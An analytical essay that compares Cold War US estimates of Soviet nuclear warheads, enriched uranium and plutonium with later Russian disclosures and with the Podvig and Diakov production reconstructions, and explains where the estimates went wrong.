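The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere. The Soviets moved their tests underground, where the rock trapped nearly all the debris. Seismographs still gave a rough yield, but without the debris analysts could no longer measure efficiency. A 20-kiloton explosion might come from 6 kilograms of plutonium at an efficiency of 19 percent or from 3 kilograms at 38 percent. The amount of fissile material in two-stage weapons was even harder to estimate, because much of their energy comes from fusion and from natural uranium.

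The debris record stopped while Soviet designs were still changing. The last atmospheric series, in 1962, included new designs of 13 and 24 megatons. The small warheads for Soviet multiple-warhead missiles came later. If designers reduced the material in an average warhead by a third, an analyst who kept using the old figure would underestimate the maximum stockpile by a third.

The upper limit was also becoming less useful. In 1961 the agencies still thought a shortage of fissile material was holding back part of the Soviet forces. As stocks grew, the number of weapons depended more on how many the armed forces wanted, and the best evidence for that was their delivery systems.

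### Counting launchers and storage sites

Satellites could photograph missile silos, submarines and bomber bases, so analysts could count the long-range launchers and multiply by the number of warheads on each. US intelligence did not know exactly how many warheads the Soviets had put on their multiple-warhead missiles, so Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, used either the number a missile could carry or the number that arms control treaties assigned to it. This probably overstated the number of deployed warheads. But the Soviets undoubtedly also kept some warheads in reserve, and nobody outside knew how many. Norris and Cochran found that even the US government had no "empirical truth" about Soviet forces, only estimates that differed between agencies.

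Short-range weapons were much harder to count, because the same gun or aircraft could deliver nuclear munitions or conventional ones. A CIA paper (1972) on Warsaw Pact forces in central Europe covers Scud and FROG missiles and artillery, maps the Scud brigades, and discusses where their warheads were stored. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) gives the results of this approach at the end of the Cold War.

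| Delivery system | Number counted | Estimated warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for short-range missiles | 1,600 | 2,500–6,000 |
| Artillery pieces in active units | 9,000 | 1,500–3,000 |
| Air force and air defence aircraft | 6,700 | 2,000–3,500 |
| Ships and submarines | 382 | 1,000–2,000 |
| Naval aircraft | 1,370 | 300–800 |

Including a small number of nuclear land mines, the total came to between about 7,500 and 15,000 warheads. Most of this range came from uncertainty about how many warheads there were for each piece of equipment. The estimate implies between 1.6 and 3.8 warheads for each missile launcher but only one shell for every three to six guns. According to the memorandum, its equipment counts include everything technically able to deliver a nuclear weapon, whether or not warheads or trained crews were available, and the Soviets would have assigned fewer systems to nuclear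 missions.

The agencies also knew of 146 places where the Soviets stored tactical warheads, 118 attached to particular combat units and 28 larger national sites. Their estimate of the total averages 51 to 103 warheads per site. Photographs could show the size of a bunker but not how full it was. *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity* (Handler, 1999) cites Russian analysts who thought rear-area stores held between 118 and 220 percent of their nominal capacity after Moscow withdrew its tactical weapons from the other republics. This was an exceptional period, but an analyst who assumed each store was exactly full could have missed more than half of the warheads.

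Outsiders still use this method. *Atomic Accounting* (2012), from the London defence institute RUSI, tries to work out the rules Russia uses to assign warheads to each type of unit. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) likewise estimates that about 4,309 warheads are assigned to long-range launchers and shorter-range forces.

### Mikhailov's figure of 45,000

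In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought* reported that this was 12,000 more than generally believed. The implied Western figure, 33,000, matches a July 1989 estimate from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group whose analysts included Norris and Cochran. The newspaper's *Soviets Reported Phasing Out Older Warheads* covered that estimate when it came out.

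It was therefore an independent estimate, and the US government's view was less definite. Lawrence Gershwin, the CIA's national intelligence officer for strategic programmes, told Congress in May 1992 that the former Soviet Union had 30,000 nuclear weapons, plus or minus 5,000. He called the estimate of tactical weapons "highly uncertain". The CIA estimated that Moscow planned to dismantle about 1,200 strategic weapons and between 5,000 and 12,000 tactical ones.

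Mikhailov also said that 32,000 warheads remained in May 1993, which implies an average fall of about 2,000 a year since the peak. At that rate there would have been about 34,000 when Gershwin testified, just inside the CIA's upper limit of 35,000. In mid-1989 there would have been roughly 39,000 or 40,000, so the Council's figure for that year was probably 6,000 or 7,000 too low. The gap of 12,000 seems to come partly from comparing that figure with the peak three years earlier.

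Warheads in storage may account for much of the remaining gap. *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero 1995) divides the 32,000 warheads of mid-1993 into 15,000 active and 17,000 in storage or awaiting disassembly. An analyst who estimates warheads from launchers will tend to miss those that no longer have one. The Council assigned about 13,000 of the 33,000 warheads in its total to long-range weapons. Satellites and treaties had made these weapons fairly easy to count, so the missing warheads were probably mostly short-range or retired.

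Mikhailov's figures also have problems. In June 1992 he and a colleague said that the stockpile had fallen by 20 percent since 1986, which would leave 36,000 warheads. To reach 32,000 by May 1993, Russia would have had to dismantle about 4,000 warheads in eleven months, twice the average rate he gave. His numbers are probably accurate only to within a few thousand warheads.

Mikhailov's peak of 45,000 warheads in 1986 is also hard to reconcile with the total the Soviets ever built, which Russian sources put at about 55,000. It would mean that the Soviets had scrapped at most 10,000 in 37 years. The United States built some 70,000 and never had more than about 32,500 at once, so it replaced old warheads much more often. Either the Soviets kept theirs for an unusually long time, or Mikhailov's figure included many that they had retired but not yet taken apart. In the second case, the Western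 estimate of usable weapons was more accurate than it seemed.

Later public tables have not resolved the difference. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table reproduced by the Indian disarmament group CNDP, shows the Soviet stockpile growing by fewer than 2,000 warheads a year from 1981 to 1985, then by 5,803 in 1986 to reach exactly 45,000. Mikhailov described the growth as rather steady, so the jump looks like the result of joining his figure to an older Western series. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) gives a peak of just over 40,700, about what one more year of growth at the 1981-1985 rate would have produced.

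The quantity of fissile material cannot show which peak warhead count is right. The stock of more than 1,200 tonnes of weapon uranium that Mikhailov reported would provide about 27 kilograms for each of 45,000 warheads or 36 kilograms for each of 33,000. Both averages are plausible for an arsenal with many two-stage weapons, and analysts had no fresh test debris after 1962 from which to measure the true one.

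## What Russia disclosed after 1991 and how total production was reconstructed

Russia has still not declared how much plutonium or HEU the Soviet Union made for weapons, so analysts can check the Cold War estimates only against reconstructions. Mikhailov's remark about the uranium stock is the closest to an official total. The most detailed reconstructions appeared in 2011, when Podvig estimated HEU production and Diakov estimated plutonium production.

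### Official statements and agreements

In October 1989 a Soviet diplomat told the United Nations that the country was ending HEU production, but gave no quantity. Russia has since published figures for parts of its stock. It reports its civilian plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but NTI found that it does not report how much weapon-grade plutonium it has. Three agreements with the United States cover particular batches of weapon material.

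| Material | Amount | What Russia agreed to do | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU from weapons | 500 tonnes | Dilute it and sell it as reactor fuel (1993) | Completed in 2013 |
| Plutonium from the last three production reactors | About 15 tonnes | Keep it out of weapons, with US monitoring (1997) | Apparently still in force at the start of 2025, but inspections unlikely |
| Surplus weapon-grade plutonium | 34 tonnes, including 9 of the 15 above | Dispose of it (2000) | Russia suspended it in 2016 and withdrew in October 2025 |

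The 1997 agreement at first required Russia to convert the three reactors by the end of 2000 so that they would stop making weapon-grade plutonium (Bellona, 2001). Russia never converted them, and they kept running until other power stations could heat the nearby cities. Sources differ slightly on how much plutonium the reactors made. *Russia no longer produces weapon materials* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2010) says they made 18 tonnes after 1994.

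It is unclear whether the 2000 agreement was ever legally in force. University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Russia formally withdraws from the Protocol for the elimination of military plutonium* says it took effect in July 2011. But IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) points out that Russia never officially published the law ratifying it, so the law could not take effect. Russia has not disposed of any plutonium under the agreement. A 2016 presidential decree still seems to bar military use of the 34 tonnes, because the law on withdrawal did not revoke it. Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2025) adds that neither country needs the material, which is a more practical reason to expect restraint.

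These amounts set a minimum for Soviet production but are little help in estimating the total. The amount declared surplus also depends on policy. Russia first declared 50 tonnes of plutonium surplus and later cut this to 34, according to Bellona, although it had not used up any of the difference.

A 2004 letter reported as disclosing the size of Russia's stocks of weapon material probably gave only the capacity of a planned store. Alexander Rumyantsev, the head of Russia's nuclear agency, wrote it that November about a storage site at Mayak, the plutonium complex at Ozersk. Bellona reported that the letter revealed between 599 and 626 tonnes of weapon material outside warheads, made up of 533 tonnes of HEU and 67 to 93 tonnes of plutonium. But the letter also describes a store with about 33,300 containers for uranium and 16,700 for plutonium. With 16 kilograms of uranium or 4 to 5.6 kilograms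 of plutonium in each container, the full store would hold exactly the amounts reported. Rumyantsev had already cancelled half of the planned building.

### Histories, memoirs and archive documents

Most of what outsiders know comes from less formal sources. According to Diakov, Russia lifted much of the secrecy around its nuclear complex in 1995. Former employees and the plants then began to publish histories. *The Atomic Project of the USSR*, a collection edited by Lev Ryabev, published government documents from 1945 to 1954 that had been secret.

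The documents include production figures that Soviet leaders saw. Diakov used a report from Beria to Stalin, among other papers, to establish that the first reactor made 16.5 kilograms of plutonium in 1948 and 19 kilograms in 1949. The 1949 figure was low because so much water leaked into the reactor that the operators stopped it for about three months to replace the channel linings.

The collection ends just as production began to grow. By the end of 1954 the Soviet Union had made about 1.2 tonnes of plutonium, less than 1 percent of the eventual total. For later years, analysts depend mainly on start-up dates, design figures and remarks in plant histories about how much capacity had grown.

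### Reconstructing enriched uranium

Podvig began by estimating how much enrichment work the four Soviet plants could do each year. One history gives the initial output of the first diffusion plant at Verkh-Neivinsk as 0.178 kilogram a day of uranium enriched to 75 percent, or 65 kilograms a year. Each kilogram takes about 159 SWU, so the plant's capacity was roughly 10,000 SWU a year.

Other accounts describe the later growth only in relative terms, such as a hundredfold rise between 1950 and the end of 1957. An error in the starting figure would carry through to every figure calculated from these multiples, so Podvig also used data on individual machines. For example, the reported number of centrifuges in the first large centrifuge plant fits the capacity he had calculated from the site's growth. For Krasnoyarsk-45 and Angarsk, he had to assume that the diffusion machines were like those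 at the other plants.

The yearly capacities add up to about 400 million SWU by the end of 1987. The next step is to subtract the separative work that did not go into weapons.

| Use | Millions of SWU |
|---|---|
| Fuel for VVER-440 power reactors | 29.0 |
| Fuel for VVER-1000 power reactors | 14.2 |
| Fuel for RBMK power reactors, the Chernobyl type | 6.6 |
| Fuel for two fast-neutron reactors | 15.8 |
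| Fuel for smaller power reactors | 1.0 |
| Exports to Western Europe | 40 |
| **Power fuel and exports, rounded** | **107** |
| Fuel for submarines, warships and icebreakers | 28.5 |
| Medium-enriched fuel for research reactors | 0.5 |

The power reactors' fuel use is fairly easy to estimate. Each of the 36 VVER-440 reactors held 42 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent. By the end of 1989 they had run for a combined 336 years, and operators replaced about a third of the fuel each year. Including the first loads, the reactors had received 148 full cores, or 6,200 tonnes of fuel. Naval fuel is harder to estimate, because Podvig had to estimate how much uranium each type of submarine reactor held and how often the navy refuelled it. He considered his naval estimate accurate to about 20 percent.

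The separative work left for weapon-grade uranium is

400 − 107 − 28.5 − 0.5 = 264 million SWU.

To convert the 264 million SWU into a mass of HEU, Podvig assumed that the plants used uranium recovered from plutonium reactors, which contains 0.667 percent uranium-235 instead of the natural 0.711, and that the average tails assay was 0.265 percent. With these values, a kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium takes about 211 SWU and 223 kilograms of feed, so the total would make about 1,250 tonnes of HEU from 280,000 tonnes of recovered uranium. If the plants had used only natural uranium, the same separative work would have made about 1,300 tonnes.

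The margin of 120 tonnes either way comes mostly from the first step. Podvig put the uncertainty in total enrichment work at 5 percent, or 20 million SWU, mainly because the dates of many upgrades are unclear. The estimates for power and naval fuel could each be off by another 6 or 7 million. If these errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is

√(20² + 7² + 6²) ≈ 22 million SWU,

which he converts to 110 tonnes of HEU. The tails assay adds an error of about 40 tonnes, and combining the two in the same way gives 120.

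Subtracting the enrichment work that went to other uses raises the percentage error, because an uncertainty of 20 million SWU is 5 percent of the 400 million total but nearly 8 percent of the remaining 264 million. The 5 percent is also a judgement rather than a measurement. If the total enrichment work were uncertain by 10 percent, the margin on the HEU would be about 200 tonnes. Even the published uncertainty about Russia's HEU exceeds the combined HEU stocks of every other country except the United States, according to IPFM's *Global Fissile Material*.

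The supply of recovered uranium provides a partial check on the HEU estimate. The Soviet Union had made about 115 tonnes of plutonium by the end of 1988. At 420 grams of plutonium per tonne of fuel, this would have left roughly 275,000 tonnes of uranium to enrich, close to the 280,000 tonnes that the estimate requires. At a tails assay of 0.3 percent, the plants would have needed about 320,000 tonnes, so the check supports a lower tails assay, unless the plants also used natural uranium to make HEU.

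### Mikhailov's uranium figure

Mikhailov, who had access to the real figures as minister of atomic energy, spoke publicly about the uranium stock in September 1993. The Los Angeles Times, summarising a New York Times report, put the stock at more than 1,200 tonnes, over twice what was commonly believed. The United States had agreed in 1992 to buy 500 tonnes, apparently thinking this was most of what Russia had.

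Mikhailov told a trade journal the same month that the 500 tonnes were "somewhere around 40 percent" of Russia's reserves, which implies a stock of about 1,250 tonnes. That matches Podvig's central estimate, but Mikhailov's percentage was approximate. A share of 38 to 42 percent would put the stock between 1,190 and 1,320 tonnes.

Mikhailov was also describing only what Russia still had, while Podvig estimated everything the Soviet Union had produced, including HEU later used in production reactors, research reactors and nuclear tests or lost in waste. Podvig's figures suggest that these uses and losses had taken some 50 or 60 tonnes by 1993, which would leave about 1,200. Outsiders do not know whether Mikhailov counted uranium set aside for naval fuel, which Podvig left out of the 1,250 tonnes. Mikhailov's statement is still the best evidence that the reconstruction is about the right size,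 because if the Soviet Union had made only 800 tonnes, he would have had to exaggerate by half.

### Reconstructing plutonium

Diakov calculated each reactor's annual plutonium output from the heat it generated. The larger reactors made 420 grams of plutonium per tonne of natural uranium at a burnup of 468 megawatt-days, or about 0.9 gram per megawatt-day. They also contained a few HEU fuel rods that generated heat but made hardly any plutonium, which lowers the overall figure to 0.87 gram.

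Power was harder to establish because Soviet engineers kept raising it. Kurchatov proposed running the first reactor at 170 to 190 megawatts in winter and 140 to 150 in summer, when the cooling water was warmer. In 1952 the Soviets began a systematic programme to increase power further. They widened the gap through which water flowed past the fuel, found aluminium alloys that resisted corrosion, and replaced air with nitrogen to keep the graphite from burning away.

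| Reactors | Design power (megawatts) | Power after upgrades (megawatts) | Plutonium in a normal later year (kg per reactor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozersk: A | 100 | 900 | 207 |
| Ozersk: three AV reactors | 300 | 1,200 | 270 |
| Seversk: I-1 and EI-2 | 400 | 1,200 | 270 |
| Seversk: three ADE reactors | 1,450 | 1,900 | 500 |
| Zheleznogorsk: three underground reactors | 1,450 | 2,000 | 405–505 |

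Diakov's annual figures imply a capacity factor of about 0.7 for the AV reactors and 0.83 for the ADE reactors at Seversk. The next table gives their cumulative totals at selected dates.

| End of year | Ozersk (tonnes) | Seversk (tonnes) | Zheleznogorsk (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1961 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| 1970 | 12.8 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 39.0 |
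| 1980 | 22.4 | 34.0 | 24.6 | 81.0 |
| 1991 | 30.9 | 54.9 | 39.4 | 125.2 |
| 2010 | 30.9 | 68.3 | 45.7 | 144.9 |

The final total is about 145 tonnes, plus or minus 8 tonnes. Uncertainty about how quickly operators raised each reactor's power contributes 5 tonnes, and uncertainty about the level they eventually reached contributes 6. Diakov assumed that the older reactors took 6 to 12 years to reach full power and the newer ones 3 to 5. Overheated fuel or damaged channels stopped reactors for days or weeks about 150 times, but not knowing the exact length of these shutdowns adds less than a tonne of uncertainty.

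To estimate how much of this plutonium remained, Diakov subtracted 17 tonnes: 5.5 tonnes left in reprocessing waste, 7 tonnes lost in making weapon parts, 3.9 tonnes used in tests, 0.5 tonnes in research assemblies and 0.1 tonnes in three sunken submarines. In the early 1950s, reprocessing left about 13 percent of the plutonium in the waste. The subtractions leave a stock of about 128 tonnes, or 88 tonnes without the 40 that Russia had promised to keep out of weapons.

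### The newest stock estimates

IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) also puts Russia's plutonium in or available for weapons at about 88 tonnes at the start of 2025. This figure adds no new evidence for the reconstruction, because the panel bases it on the same kind of reactor-by-reactor calculation and Russia has made no weapon plutonium since 2010. The update lists another 116.1 tonnes as unavailable for weapons, but the components (66.1 tonnes of civilian plutonium and batches of 25 and 15 tonnes from the weapons programme) add up to 106.1 tonnes. The smaller number is almost certainly right, because adding it to the 88 tonnes gives a sum close to the panel's total of 193 tonnes for the start of 2024.

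IPFM's *Countries* gives Russia's HEU stock as 680 tonnes at the start of 2024. Podvig had expected about 655 tonnes to remain once Russia finished diluting the 500 tonnes for the United States. The difference of about 25 tonnes is much smaller than the 120-tonne margin on his estimate.

### How well the reconstructions can test the old estimates

Earlier reconstructions show that the published margins may be too narrow. Bukharin (1996), in *Analysis of the Size and Quality of Uranium Inventories in Russia*, estimated that the Soviet Union had made 1,430 tonnes of HEU. With little information about individual plants, he assumed that enrichment capacity grew linearly from zero in 1950 to 8.3 million SWU a year in 1962, and from there to 20 million in 1991. Podvig's plant histories imply only about half as much capacity in 1962. Bukharin also assumed that the plants left less uranium-235 in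 their tails, which takes more enrichment work per kilogram of product.

The plutonium estimate fell even further, from Bukharin's 177 tonnes to Diakov's figure of about 130 tonnes by the end of 1994. Much of the difference comes from reactor power, because Bukharin assumed a combined 22,565 megawatts and the upgraded reactors in Diakov's estimate total about 18,600. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT, the Moscow institute where Diakov works, had earlier estimated about 126 tonnes for the Cold War, almost the same as his later figure for the end of 1991.

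Stock estimates also changed quickly when analysts reassessed them. *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2009) estimated that Russia had about 950 tonnes of HEU. The following year's estimate was 760 tonnes, and dilution for the United States can explain only a small part of the fall.

The United States is the only nuclear-armed country to have declared its production by site and year, according to the *Editors’ Note* (2011) that introduced the two Russian reconstructions. Later measurements of waste showed that the American declaration did not properly account for almost 3 tonnes of plutonium. No one has done a similar check of Russia's reconstructed figures against waste.

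A reconstruction tests an old estimate only where the two rely on different information. If an American analyst in 1965 and a researcher in 2011 both assumed that a reactor ran at 80 percent of capacity when it really ran at 70 percent, both would overestimate its plutonium production by 14 percent, and the reconstruction would wrongly seem to confirm the earlier estimate.

The Russian reconstructions share assumptions with earlier Western work. Podvig took his performance figures for several generations of centrifuge from a 1997 book by the Western analysts David Albright, Frans Berkhout and William Walker. Podvig and Diakov also used American experience where they lacked Russian data, as Cold War analysts had. Diakov assumed that Soviet workshops lost 5 percent of their plutonium because American ones had. Podvig doubled the American figure for HEU losses because the Soviets had made almost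 twice as much HEU. These losses are small and affect the remaining stock more than total production.

The two reconstructions are also not entirely independent, because the check on HEU from the supply of recovered uranium works only if the plutonium estimate is right. Podvig knew Mikhailov's figure when he made his own estimate, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if he hadn't.

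The reconstructions are most useful as a test where they draw on Soviet records that American analysts never saw. For plutonium, these records chiefly cover the period up to 1954. Later start-up and shutdown dates are also well documented, but annual output depends much more on assumptions. In Diakov's tables, the three AV reactors drop to half output one at a time, for a year each, in 1966–1968, 1972–1974 and 1981–1983. A pattern this regular looks more like an assumed repair schedule than a record of what happened. If a repair took place a year earlier or later than assumed, the figure for that year would be wrong by 135 kilograms, but the cumulative total would hardly change.

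## How far the estimates were from the reconstructed totals

In 1961 the US agencies somewhat overestimated how much weapon-grade uranium the Soviet Union had made, and they expected far too much growth over the next five years. By 1971 they were underestimating the amount of uranium made, while their plutonium figures from that year look about a quarter too high. These findings compare three national estimates, made in 1954, 1961 and 1971, with the reconstructions by Podvig and Diakov, so they depend on the accuracy of those reconstructions.

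### Adding up the enrichment plants

Podvig gives each enrichment plant's capacity at certain dates, but not how much uranium the plants had made by mid-1961 or mid-1966. A rough sum is possible if the plants ran at full capacity, grew evenly between the dated figures, and reached any capacity dated only to a year at the end of that year. Verkh-Neivinsk, for example, had a capacity of 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957 and 1.8 million at the end of 1962, which puts it at 1.53 million in mid-1961. In those three and a half years it did

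(0.90 + 1.53) / 2 × 3.5 ≈ 4.25 million SWU.

The plant had done just under 2 million SWU before 1958, so its total by mid-1961 was about 6.2 million. The table gives the results for all four plants, in millions of SWU.

| Plant | To mid-1961 | Mid-1961 to mid-1966 | Mid-1966 to mid-1971 | Mid-1971 to mid-1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verkh-Neivinsk | 6.2 | 9.6 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Tomsk | 4.9 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
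| Angarsk | 1.4 | 6.4 | 11.1 | 13.0 |
| Krasnoyarsk-45 | 0 | 1.9 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| All plants | 12.5 | 24.4 | 48.4 | 70.3 |
| Running total | 12.5 | 36.9 | 85.3 | 155.6 |
| **Equivalent in weapon-grade uranium (tonnes)** | **63** | **185** | **427** | **778** |

The last row assumes 200 SWU per kilogram, which follows from Podvig's tails assay for diffusion plants (0.3 percent) and feed recovered from reactors. Using his average for the whole period, 211 SWU per kilogram, would lower the tonnages by 5 percent. Extending the same method to the end of 1987 gives about 385 million SWU, within 4 percent of Podvig's total of 400 million.

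These tonnages count all enrichment work as if it had produced weapon-grade uranium, even the work that went into fuel for submarines and power stations. They are comparable with the agencies' estimates because the agencies also expressed total production this way and subtracted reactor fuel afterwards.

### The estimates and the reconstructions

Quantities in the next table are in tonnes, and a ratio above 1 means the estimate was too high. The 1961 figures come from NonPro Archive, and the 1971 figures from a declassified national estimate in BACM Research's *Chernobyl Nuclear Accident Documents*. Independent analysts made the public estimates without access to secret data.

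| Made in | Type | Subject | Estimate | Range | Reconstructed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Government | Plutonium made in 1952 and 1953 | 0.55 | 0.47–0.63 | 0.5–0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1961 | Government | Uranium by mid-1961 | 76 | – | 63 | 1.2 |
| 1961 | Government | Uranium by mid-1966 (forecast) | 285 | – | 185 | 1.5 |
| 1971 | Government | Uranium by mid-1966 | 210 | 140–300 | 185 | 1.1 |
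| 1971 | Government | Uranium by mid-1971 | 360 | 240–550 | 427 | 0.8 |
| 1971 | Government | Uranium by mid-1976 (forecast) | 510 | 340–800 | 778 | 0.7 |
| 1971 | Government | Plutonium equivalent by mid-1966 | 29 | 24–34 | 21 | 1.4 |
| 1971 | Government | Plutonium equivalent by mid-1971 | 55 | 48–62 | 43 | 1.3 |
| 1971 | Government | Plutonium equivalent by mid-1976 (forecast) | 85 | 74–96 | 65 | 1.3 |
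| 1986 | Public | Plutonium by the end of 1983 (upper limit) | 114 | 95–133 | 93 | 1.2 |
| Early 1990s | Public | Plutonium by the end of 1991 (upper limit) | 140 | 120–160 | 125 | 1.1 |
| Early 1990s | Public | Uranium stock in 1993 | 500–600 | – | 1,200 | 0.4–0.5 |

The 1954 entry is calculated from the CIA's range for reactor power, assuming a capacity factor of 0.8. The 1986 entry uses the conversion from krypton to plutonium that American analysts adopted a few years later.

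Analysts estimating a country's production can misjudge how much it has made so far (an error of level), how fast its output will grow (projection), what equipment its plants use (technology) or where the plants are (location). Estimates of Soviet production contained all four kinds of error, and some distorted the totals far more than others.

### Level and projection in 1961

The agencies' 1961 estimate of 76 tonnes was 13 tonnes above the reconstructed total. This was a modest error, and some of the difference could come from uncertainty in the reconstruction. The reconstructed total would be 73 tonnes if the engineers at Verkh-Neivinsk had finished their upgrades at the start of 1958, and 57 tonnes if the upgrades had added nothing before mid-1961.

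A wrong assumption about efficiency could explain the whole excess. If the agencies assumed that Verkh-Neivinsk was as efficient as American plants for even just the two years before mid-1961, they would have overestimated its separative work by 2.5 million SWU, enough for about 13 tonnes of uranium.

The forecast for mid-1966 was much further off, exceeding the reconstructed total by 100 tonnes. Of that excess, 13 tonnes came from overestimating the starting stock and 87 from overestimating production over the next five years. The agencies expected the Soviets to make 209 tonnes in that time, or about 42 a year, while the reconstruction gives about 24 a year. Making 42 tonnes a year takes 8.4 million SWU annually, and the Soviet plants did not have that much capacity until about the end of 1967.

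Past growth may have misled the forecasters. By Podvig's figures, Soviet enrichment capacity grew more than twentyfold between the end of 1953 and mid-1961, as new plants opened and engineers replaced early machines with much better ones. It did not quite double over the next five years. Anyone who expected growth to continue at the pace of the 1950s, or even somewhat more slowly, would have forecast too much.

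The agencies had corrected most of this error by 1971, when they estimated production up to mid-1966 at 210 tonnes instead of 285. They had also issued estimates in 1964, 1965, 1967 and 1969, so they had several chances to lower the figure. Military planners who used the 1961 forecast in the meantime would have assumed the Soviets had 50% more uranium than they did.

Plutonium was easier to forecast. In 1954 the CIA expected total Soviet reactor power to reach 2,100 to 2,400 megawatts in 1957. Diakov's account suggests that the main plutonium reactors had reached about 2,300 megawatts by then, with 600 at the first reactor, about 1,300 at the three AV reactors and at least 400 at Tomsk. Including the reactors that made tritium would bring the total to nearly 2,900. The forecast was therefore about right without the tritium reactors and somewhat low with them, although it was made only three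 years ahead, compared with five for the uranium forecast.

### Why the uranium error changed sign

In the 1971 estimate, cumulative uranium production rises by exactly 30 tonnes a year from 1966 to 1976. That was close to the plants' reconstructed capacity of about 33 tonnes a year in mid-1966, but capacity grew to 64 tonnes by mid-1971 and 78 by mid-1976. As a result, the estimated total, which was still slightly too high in 1968, became too low in about 1969.

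Most of the growth that the agencies missed came from centrifuges. The agencies estimated 150 tonnes of new production between mid-1966 and mid-1971, 92 tonnes less than the reconstructed total. Centrifuges provided about 15 million separative work units (SWU) in those years, enough to produce about 75 tonnes. Improved diffusion machines at Angarsk and new ones at Krasnoyarsk-45 could account for the rest.

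By 1971, the agencies correctly thought that the Soviets had probably taken some older diffusion buildings out of operation, according to a text from that year that BACM Research reproduces. They also wrote that the evidence could fit the Soviets replacing diffusion equipment in such buildings with centrifuges, which had happened.

The agencies did not adjust their production figures to reflect this suspicion. They had no basis for estimating the effect of the changes, so they assumed that production would continue at the existing rate. They also reasoned that the Soviets had already accumulated so much uranium, and would lose so much production while replacing equipment, that new machines could hardly change the total within five years. In the reconstruction, the plants did enough work in those five years to make about 350 tonnes, compared with the agencies' forecast of 150. But even the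 reconstructed total for 1976 falls just inside the agencies' range of 340 to 800 tonnes.

That range was wide because the agencies acknowledged how little they knew. They called their uranium methods indirect and thought the true figure was near the middle of the range or somewhat above it, which was a good guide for 1971. Censors removed the pages that explained the calculation but left two headings, "Tails Method" and "Electric Power and Efficiency Method". The first method presumably used the depleted uranium that the plants discarded, and the second could not have measured the output of centrifuges.

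### Plutonium and the missing site

In 1971 the agencies were more confident about plutonium than about uranium, but the reconstruction suggests they had less reason to be. They called their plutonium method "reasonably direct" and gave a range of 48 to 62 tonnes of plutonium equivalent by mid-1971. Diakov's figures imply about 41 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. Plutonium equivalent also includes tritium, and the separate reactors that made it add roughly 2 tonnes, judging by their power and operating dates. The total of about 43 tonnes is below the agencies' range, while their uranium ranges include the reconstructed figure at all three dates.

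Diakov's figure is also uncertain, especially for these years, because most of the increases in reactor power took place before 1970. If the Soviets raised power faster than he assumed, the total could be about 48 tonnes, at the bottom of the agencies' range. About two thirds of the gap between the agencies' estimate and Diakov's figure had accumulated by mid-1966. For the year to mid-1970, the agencies estimated 5.5 tonnes, roughly a fifth more than the reconstruction.

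The agencies may have overestimated the total even though they had good figures for individual reactors. In 1971 they put the thermal power of the two newest reactors at Tomsk at 1,900 megawatts each, the figure Diakov later took from Russian sources. But they probably did not calculate the total by adding up the output of each reactor. Their estimate lists only Kyshtym and Tomsk as plutonium sites, and by Diakov's account the reactors there had made about 29 tonnes by mid-1971, while the agencies' total was nearly twice that. They specified that the total was for plutonium already separated at chemical plants, which is the quantity that krypton-85 measurements are used to estimate.

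The missing site was Krasnoyarsk-26, which had made about 12 tonnes, more than a quarter of all Soviet plutonium. The estimate does not list it, although by Bukharin's account US intelligence had identified the site by 1965. Perhaps the agencies knew it was a nuclear site but were not yet sure enough what it produced to list it. Leaving it out did not make their total too low, probably because the krypton measurements covered every site.

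An error in converting krypton releases to plutonium may instead explain why the total was too high. If the agencies assumed that separating a kilogram of plutonium released 14 terabecquerels of krypton when the true figure was 17, they would have overestimated the plutonium by about a fifth. The public krypton estimate by von Hippel and colleagues also exceeded the reconstruction, by about 20 percent for the period through 1983. Reprocessing of power-reactor fuel can explain part of that excess, but not the excess in 1971, when the Soviets had not yet begun reprocessing it. The reconstruction may also be too low. Diakov based it on reactor histories, while both higher estimates were based on krypton in the air, so the disagreement is a reason to doubt either method.

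### The low uranium figure of the early 1990s

By the early 1990s, the common Western figure for enriched uranium was less than half of what Russia had. *A view from the top*, a trade journal's 1993 interview with Mikhailov, puts the best estimates until then at 500 to 600 tonnes. Secret estimates may have been no better, since the US government apparently believed the 500 tonnes it had agreed to buy were most of the supply.

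Such a low figure could have come from extending the 1971 estimate. Besides total production, the agencies estimated how much uranium was available for weapons after subtracting material in processing, tests and reactor fuel. Their middle figure for weapons uranium was 280 tonnes for mid-1971 and 350 for mid-1976, rising by 15 tonnes a year in the last years of the forecast. If analysts had kept adding 15 tonnes a year until the Soviets stopped production in 1988, they would have reached about 530 tonnes, in the middle of the range that was common in the early 1990s.

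The match could be a coincidence, because the agencies had warned that their projection might become increasingly wrong after 1976 and had almost two decades to revise it. But the match shows that the secret estimates could have shared the error without any new mistake. Total production, projected in the same way, would have reached 870 tonnes by 1988, still much too low but closer to the reconstructed 1,250. How low a figure looked in 1993 therefore depended partly on whether it covered all Soviet production or only the material left for weapons.

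Moscow had confirmed that it used centrifuges four years before Mikhailov's interview, but this alone did not correct the total. To calculate the extra tonnes, analysts had to know when each plant had installed its machines and then recalculate about 25 years of output. Some had evidently tried, since *Highly enriched uranium (HEU) politics*, another article in the same journal, reports that higher estimates had been circulating for some time before Mikhailov spoke.

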